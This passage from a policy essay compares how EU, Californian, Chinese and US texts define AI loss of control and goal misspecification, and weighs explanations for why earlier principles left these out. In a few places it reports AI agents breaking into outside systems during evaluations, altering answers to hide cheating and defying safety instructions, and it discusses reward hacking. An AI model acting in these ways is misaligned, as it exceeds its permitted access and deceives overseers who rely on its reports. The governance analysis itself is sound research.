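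In California, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for example for failing to report an incident or breaking its own published framework. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The EU maximum would be €15 million, or 3 percent, for a company with a turnover of €500 million, and €3 billion for one with a turnover of €100 billion. A California fine would be negligible for a company of that larger size, though the publicity might hurt it more.

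### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

At the federal level, the United States has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so the Accord's name doesn't mean that it is about machines far more capable than people. A researcher who searches American documents for "superintelligence", as Zeng and colleagues did in 2018, will now find texts about ordinary software.

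In the Accord, the companies agreed to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment" in training and in use, and gave cyberattacks and biological and chemical dangers as examples of what to look for. They also agreed to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". But the Accord's text, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports layer by layer, does not define alignment or mention people losing control of AI. The word "controls" appears often, and means a company's own safeguards and procedures.

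The Accord comes closest to addressing loss of control in its promise on hacking. Mascellino reports that the promise followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The signatories responded to the failure that had just embarrassed them, and described it by its visible result, hacking. A model that pursued the wrong goal without hacking anything would be covered under "alignment", if at all.

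The companies are to set up four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. Under the Accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", which is narrower than assessing whether the model is doing what people intend. If OpenAI had audited its boat-racing benchmark this way, the auditor could have confirmed that the monitoring recorded every point correctly, and the boat would have passed even though it wasn't doing what OpenAI intended. A good auditor might also ask whether the company was monitoring the right thing, but the Accord doesn't require that.

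Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, similarly argued in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The same objection applies to California's law and the EU code, since companies write their own frameworks under both. It applies less strongly there because Californian and European officials can penalise a company that breaks its duties.

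The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The signatories accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

They agreed on dates in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that, after a meeting on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, the White House announced that the six companies would set up their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies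 also set a January date for reviews by their boards. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so early audits may have to rely on each company's own standards.

Three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published a federal definition in October 2026. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* defines an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and thereby compromise the limits or safeguards their operator has imposed. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker directs the agent, which separates loss of control from misuse. It does not require injury, lasting damage or any difficulty in regaining control. The guidance is voluntary and came after the Accord, but the companies could adopt the definition in their January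 standards.

### The texts compared

| Text | Risk named | Definition given | Who must act | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Issues of control" and self-copying, both in the preamble | None | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Restriction or recall; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Loss of control | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Companies that sign | No separate penalty, but the Act still applies |
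| Chinese framework, 2024 | AI becoming uncontrollable | A description of how it might happen | Developers, service providers and users, as guidance | No penalty |
| Chinese framework, 2025 | Loss of control that threatens human survival | A description of how it might happen | The same groups, as guidance | No penalty |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Evading control; loss of control; deceiving the developer | None | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Up to $1 million per violation |
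| White House Accord, September 2026 | Unintended hacking; alignment | None | Six companies, voluntarily | No legal penalty |
| US agencies' key practices, October 2026 | "SI control incident" | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's limits or oversight | Organisations that train or test capable agents, voluntarily | No penalty |

The AI Act and SB 53, the two texts with legal penalties, do not define loss of control. The clearest definitions are in voluntary documents, although one of these, the EU code, has some legal weight because companies use it to show that they comply with the Act.

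These differences would affect how officials handled a case like the Hugging Face breach of 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation broke into another company's systems. The breach closely fits the American agencies' definition. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches might cover it, depending on the damage. Under SB 53 it would not count as a loss of control, because nobody died or was injured. It might count as deception, since Bengio told the UN Security Council that agents had altered their answers to hide cheating, though lawyers could dispute whether that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

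### Where goal misspecification appears

None of these texts treats goal misspecification as a risk of its own. The EU code comes closest, listing misalignment with human intent both as a possible tendency of a model and as a route to loss of control. That would include misalignment caused by a badly chosen reward, but the code doesn't separate this cause from others, such as a model learning the wrong goal from a good reward. The distinction matters because an engineer could correct the first fault by changing the reward but might need different training data for the second.

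A more useful provision is in an annex to the AI Act on technical documentation. Every provider of a general-purpose model must record what the model "is designed to optimise for", unless the model qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption. A similar rule covers high-risk systems. If such a rule had applied to the boat-racing program, OpenAI would have had to write that the program was designed to maximise the game's score. Someone reading that might have asked whether the score was the same as winning. But the annex doesn't require anyone to check that the recorded objective matches what the developer wants.

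The program steering the boat would fall outside nearly all of these rules because it was not a general-purpose model, its training used a tiny fraction of the computing power needed for either law to apply, and it harmed nobody. Under the American agencies' guidance, one could argue that circling the lagoon broke an "implicit" rule that the boat should race. That argument would be weak because the action was hardly significant and the program was doing exactly what it was rewarded for.

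A law can sensibly ignore a misspecified goal in a computer game, but regulators now mostly encounter the problem late, when it is dangerous and a powerful model resists correction or deceives its developer. Small cases of misspecified goals are common and easy to study, and developers might learn more from a duty to record and report them than from waiting for a rare catastrophe.

### Whether the new wording is converging

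These texts agree more on the dangers than on the wording. The EU code, SB 53 and the Chinese frameworks all cover dangerous weapons, cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control. The Accord covers the first two and part of the third. A drafter looking for standard headings ten years ago would have found fairness, transparency and privacy, but one writing about advanced AI today would find these dangers.

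Borrowed sentences are much rarer than in 2019, when Australia, Malta and the G20 copied whole phrases from the HLEG or the OECD. Recital 110 is the only clear recent case, and its sources are easy to identify. California's legislators and China's standards committee described AI escaping control in their own words. Their conditions also differ from each other and from the EU's. California's is injury, China's is a threat to human survival, and the EU's is a model that people can't reliably shut down.

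Two recent definitions do look related. The EU code refers to people's ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, and the UN's scientific panel wrote in September 2026 of people who cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" a system. Bengio helped write the code and co-chairs the panel. The only phrase the definitions share is "reliably direct", but their sentences have the same structure, so he or another expert may well have carried the idea from one to the other.

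The wording may have spread more slowly because it defines legal duties. A government can copy a principle with little risk, because nobody can sue over it. But a legal definition determines which companies must report and pay, so legislators have a reason to fit it to their own courts and industries, and companies have a reason to fight over each word. If this is right, governments may keep the same list of dangers for years without settling on one definition of loss of control.

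The older vocabulary is still used alongside the new. The EU code includes promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI in its overall objective, and the Chinese document puts trustworthy application and loss of control into one principle. Neither document seems to treat loss of control as a concern that needs a new label.

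## Why the concern was left out: the explanations tested against the cases

No single explanation works for every document. The White House set loss of control aside in 2016 mainly because its advisers thought AGI was decades away. The EU's expert group (HLEG) cut most of its passage on loss of control in 2019 after its members failed to agree on it. The G20 copied its principles from the OECD's, which never mentioned the subject, and there is almost no evidence about why the OECD's drafters left it out.

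The table rates seven explanations against six cases. "Strong" means the text, or someone who helped write it, supports the explanation. "Weak" means some facts fit the explanation but nothing confirms it.

| Explanation | White House, 2016 | European Parliament, 2017 | HLEG, 2019 | OECD, 2019 | G20, 2019 | Pentagon, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry pressure | Weak | None | Weak | None | None | Against |
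| Disagreement under consensus rules | None | Weak | Strong | Weak | None | None |
| AGI seemed far off | Strong | Weak | Weak | None | None | Against |
| A template from medical ethics | None | Weak | Weak | None | None | None |
| Copying | None | None | Weak | Against | Strong | None |
| Other clauses seemed to cover it | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | None | Weak |
| Too few striking examples | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | None | Against |

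These ratings are about loss of control and AGI. The omission of misspecified goals needs a separate explanation, because drafts seldom contained a passage on them that could be cut.

### Industry pressure

The cases don't fit the explanation that companies were behind the omission, because warnings were not rarest where companies had the most influence. Companies and their lobbying associations held half the seats in the HLEG, which published a draft with a warning, and far fewer in the OECD's expert group, whose principles had no warning. A former head of Google led the board that drafted the Pentagon's principles, and the board's supporting paper was unusually frank about AI that might learn to disobey.

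The best evidence of industry pressure concerns the HLEG's "red lines", the uses of AI that some members wanted Europe to rule out. Freshfields, a law firm, reported that an earlier leaked draft listed uses of AI that "should not happen on EU-territory". The draft published in December 2018 listed "critical concerns" instead, one of which was the long-term section. The group had softened its list of prohibitions before it cut the passage on AGI. The same people may have wanted both changes, but evidence of pressure over the red lines doesn't establish who was behind the AGI cut.

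More recent research supports the general charge that industry shaped EU policy. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) compared the HLEG's guidelines with the AI Act and the 2025 code of practice, coding each text for features such as the future promised, the risks named and the organisations trusted to manage them. They argue that the EU has made large technology companies partners in regulating themselves, and cite earlier criticism that compromises with industry "watered down" the guidelines. But coding the texts can't show who asked for a sentence to be removed. The 2025 code also counts against a simple version of the argument, because it makes loss of control one of four risks that companies must assess, even though Oleart and Flores Moleón describe it as co-produced with industry.

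Some academics had links to companies too. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that Luciano Floridi, like many other experts who advised the EU, had extensive funding ties to Big Tech. Floridi is one of the two academics who reportedly threatened to leave the HLEG over the long-term section. Smuha, who coordinated the group, wrote that the split over AGI often did not follow the lines between companies, academics and campaigners. Her observation is weaker evidence against industry influence if some of the academics had company funding. But we can't infer somebody's view of AGI from their funding, and companies disagreed about it. In 2016 Google's laboratory X urged the White House to take such problems seriously, while the US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI.

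In *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, Metzinger, the HLEG's best-known critic of industry, attributes Europe's slow regulation to "soft corruption" by the Big Tech lobby. He gives a different reason for the neglect of more speculative dangers, such as machines that suffer: political institutions are "systematically blind" to them and typically dismiss them as "mere science fiction".

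### Disagreement and the need for consensus

A body that needs everyone's agreement should find it harder to keep a disputed warning than one government writing alone. The HLEG fits this explanation, as does Britain, which wrote about "non-aligned" AGI in its own 2021 strategy. The summits fit less well, since China and the United States both accepted a sentence on control at Bletchley. The White House also fits less well, since it needed no other government's consent in 2016 and still set the concern aside.

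When drafters disagree, they seem to drop the reasons for a rule more often than the rule itself. The European Parliament, the Pentagon and later the OECD each adopted a rule about keeping control of AI but left out the explanation of why people might need such a rule.

Constitutional lawyers call this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing why. Such agreements are often sensible, because they let someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy and someone who fears it both vote for a stop button. But an engineer who reads only the resulting rule might design a button that works only if the system doesn't try to avoid being stopped.

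Other research on the EU's expert groups doesn't explain the HLEG's cut. Gamerdinger and Willers's *Solving AI ethics?* covers a later stage, when technical and ethical experts turned general principles into practical guidelines for particular sectors. Transcripts of the HLEG's meetings are not public, so the account depends mostly on Smuha and on the members who spoke to journalists.

### The belief that AGI was decades away

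The White House openly gave AGI's distance as a reason for leaving out loss of control. This explanation is less convincing for the AI HLEG, because people on both sides of the argument there thought AGI was distant. The group's December 2018 draft placed its long-term scenarios in "the very distant future", and Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that they were very unlikely, though he wanted to include them. The members disagreed about whether such a remote possibility belonged in the guidelines, and some doubted that it was a risk at all.

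Researchers had been talking past each other in a similar way. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes an exchange from 2016. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument Etzioni was attacking, had never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about how important and practical it was to work on the problem already.

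To decide when to start preparing for AGI, officials need to estimate both when it will arrive and how long preparation will take. The White House report cited expert estimates of AGI's arrival that ranged from 2030 to centuries away. If the necessary research takes 20 years, it should have started in 2010, six years before the report, to be finished by 2030. If AGI arrives in 2100, the same research could wait until 2080. "Decades away" was therefore a good reason to delay only if preparation would be quick or early research would be useless.

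### Medical ethics and copying

The HLEG took most of its principles from medical ethics through *AI4People*. Casiraghi (2023) traces these principles to scandals over medical research in the United States, especially the Tuskegee study, in which men with syphilis went untreated for decades. A commission set up by the American government in 1974 named three principles in its Belmont Report of 1979: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. An earlier draft had seven, and one member complained that the list was not "crisp enough". Officials liked the short list because it simplified decisions and was said to express a morality everyone shared.

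The medical ethics principles were a response to researchers who had too much power over their patients, so a drafter who starts from those cases will think first of someone who has been wronged by another person. When people lose control of an AI system, the problem is instead that nobody has enough power over it.

The template of four medical principles helps explain how the phrase "capability caution" disappeared when academics merged several lists into five principles, but it explains little else. It left room for the concern, since the AI HLEG's draft defined autonomy as "freedom from subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems", which would cover a system that had taken control from people. The draft's long-term section was separate from its principles, so they could not have displaced it. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution drew on the same four medical principles and still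 called for kill switches. The White House, the OECD and the Pentagon did not build on the medical list.

Copying explains how the omission spread but not how it began. It also doesn't explain the OECD's omission well, because the OECD's most likely source for the label "trustworthy AI" was the HLEG's draft, which contained the warning. Copying can also spread warnings. California adopted all 23 Asilomar principles, including those on catastrophic risk and self-improving systems, and the EU reused Bletchley's sentence on control in the preamble to the AI Act.

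### Oversight clauses and the shortage of examples

Some drafters may have thought that clauses on safety and human oversight already covered loss of control. The White House came close to this view when it wrote that ordinary work on security, privacy and safety was the best preparation for extreme risks. The European Parliament strengthened its demand for human control while cutting the explanation, perhaps because members thought the demand was enough, though none of them said so. By 2024, however, the OECD wanted a new clause on overriding AI systems and cited loss of control as the reason, so it evidently no longer considered the 2019 wording sufficient.

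A shortage of vivid examples would explain why so much changed in 2023, when hundreds of millions of people could try a chatbot for themselves. That year the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament (mentioned in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026). Four years earlier, the Commission's expert group had written that many people thought such concerns unrealistic.

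However, governments had many more examples by the time they left loss of control out of the Paris and New Delhi statements. Examples may matter most when a drafter has seen them personally. The Pentagon's advisers changed their text after Danny Hillis, a member of the group, described AI systems that found ways around his rules. But Jack Clark, who co-wrote the account of the boat race, was in the OECD's expert group, and the OECD's principles show no sign of that example.

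### The split between near-term and long-term research

Drafters could also have inherited a division from the experts they consulted. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists", who wanted to focus on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who wanted to focus on much more advanced AI. He thought this was the wrong thing to argue about, since both sides would benefit if society took AI seriously.

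In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) also thought it was a mistake to separate immediate problems, such as privacy and biased algorithms, from less certain ones, such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. They argued that people worried about the long term should care about today's policies and partnerships, because these could affect how things turn out later. People working on current problems, in turn, could use the long-term camp's forecasts and contingency plans. The paper came out in January 2019, while the HLEG was revising its draft.

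A year later, Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that "near-term" and "long-term" each combined four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon it affects society, how certain the problem is and how extreme the harm could be. All four are matters of degree. Neither label works well for an existing system that could have very long-lasting effects, for example by entrenching inequality. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers had neglected such cases.

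Their four questions also separate the two subjects that AI principles left out:

| Question | Self-improving AGI | A misspecified goal, as in the boat race |
|---|---|---|
| How advanced is the AI? | Far beyond anything in 2019 | Already in use by 2016 |
| How soon are the effects? | Perhaps decades away | Immediate |
| How certain is the problem? | Speculative | Observed and published |
| How extreme is the harm? | Possibly catastrophic | Usually small |

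Misspecified goals and loss of control are opposites on every question, but they are related, because a very capable system with a misspecified goal could be hard to stop. Somebody who dismissed all of alignment as "long-term" would also dismiss misspecified goals, a fault that engineers could already observe.

### The case for leaving AGI out

Many people think the drafters were right to leave AGI out. Some argue, as Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford did, that superintelligence is "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted in Baum 2016). Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) made a similar argument for AlgorithmWatch, adding that existing highly capable models urgently need governing. They object both to people who hail AI as a saviour and to those who call it an existential threat.

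The HLEG's timetable gives this argument some force. Smuha lists nine meetings, totalling 13 days, before the group adopted its guidelines. If the members talked for six hours a day, they had 78 hours, or 90 minutes for each of the 52 members, to cover everything from face recognition to disability. They were still arguing about AGI in the last hour. They had also hoped to test their checklist on a few real cases before publishing it, but ran out of time.

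Other defenders doubt that anyone could have done useful work on the problem. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. This objection is particularly strong for a document like the HLEG's because, according to Smuha, the Commission wanted practical guidance for "AI practitioners", the people and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI in their work. A hospital, for example, can check whether a diagnostic system works equally well for men and women, but it can't do anything about an AGI that might one day redesign itself.

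Another argument is moral and doesn't depend on forecasts. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that some people think we should help the worst off first, or that we have a special duty to people alive today. Someone with either view could accept that AGI might be dangerous and still give priority to helping people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused benefits.

The last argument is that an official text that repeats claims of existential risk from AI can give them more authority than the evidence supports. The subject is very uncertain, and Bareis and colleagues examined the unstated assumptions behind such claims. Metzinger made a similar complaint about the HLEG's guidelines from the opposite side. In an op-ed excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he wrote that they "pretend to know things that nobody really knows".

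People who wanted AGI included have answers to some of this. Metzinger quotes a policy paper which advises that costly precautions "can be worth the cost even for low-probability risks" when enough is at stake, and that people should be modest about their opinions when experts disagree. The HLEG's draft asked for research to reduce the uncertainty, which is much cheaper than most precautions. Ng's comparison with Mars doesn't quite work either, because several laboratories were trying to build AGI, while nobody was populating Mars.

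The defence is strongest for guidelines that engineers and hospitals are supposed to follow. It is weaker for texts addressed to governments, which can pay for research and watch for warning signs even if no company can yet do anything. The White House recommended both in 2016. Half of the OECD's text consists of recommendations to governments, including one on research funding, so a sentence about long-term risk would have fitted there.

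In 2019, the rule that principles should cover only existing systems excluded AI that acts against its operators' instructions. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems, and a UN panel concluded that training can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions. A drafter who followed the same rule today would have to include loss of control.

### Why misspecified goals were left out as well

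None of these arguments justifies leaving out misspecified goals. Nobody needed a forecast to know about the problem, because OpenAI had published its boat race example in 2016. Engineers could act on it by checking whether the score they rewarded matched what they wanted. Misspecified goals can also hurt people alive today.

Suppose a video company wants to please its viewers but rewards its AI system for the minutes they watch. Viewers watch a calm video for ten minutes on average, and 90 in 100 are glad they saw it. They watch an angry video for 25 minutes, and only 40 in 100 are glad. The system gets two and a half times as much reward for the angry video, so it will recommend that one, even though it pleases fewer than half as many people.

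Critics of such a site would probably talk about manipulation or political polarisation. The HLEG's draft warned against both, so it covered the possible harm to viewers but not the fault that caused it. A company could remove the worst videos in response but keep rewarding the system for minutes watched, and the system would then promote whatever else held people's attention.

Metzinger came closer to naming the fault. In the chapter where he complained about the dismissal of "science fiction", he also warned against specifying an AI's reward function, even accidentally, in a way that damages the common good. He listed this among dangers to social cohesion, alongside social media and surveillance, and discussed self-improving systems elsewhere. So he treated a badly chosen reward as a current problem. The chapter expands a lecture he gave at the European Parliament in October 2017, and he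 may have added the warning later, so the passage doesn't prove that he raised the subject in the HLEG.

The HLEG's draft added that its warning about AGI losing its makers' values "does not yet apply to current AI systems". That was true of the risk from systems that redesign themselves, but the draft did not discuss current systems whose makers give them the wrong goal from the start. Like the OECD, the HLEG seems to have assumed that people had given existing systems the goals they intended.

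That assumption explains more than the other explanations do. Beliefs about AGI's arrival are irrelevant to a fault in existing systems. Companies would have had more reason to resist a duty to check their goals than a paragraph on AGI, because checking would cost them money immediately. But there is no record that anyone in the HLEG or the OECD's group proposed such a duty, and if nobody did, consensus rules can't have blocked it. Some drafters may have thought that clauses on accuracy and robustness were enough, which is easy to believe if you assume that the measure of accuracy is the right one.

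The fault could have had its own principle, despite the reasonable objections that engineers correct bad rewards all the time and that a boat going round in circles in a computer game is too minor to concern ministers. Engineers also correct biased data all the time, and every major set of principles covers fairness. Experts disagreed about the harder question of whether small failures of this kind reveal anything about far more capable systems, but a government didn't need to settle it before asking developers to write down what they want a system to do, what they reward it for and how the two might differ.

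Australia's principles and the supporting paper by the Pentagon's advisers both came close to this in 2019, in passages that did not mention AGI.
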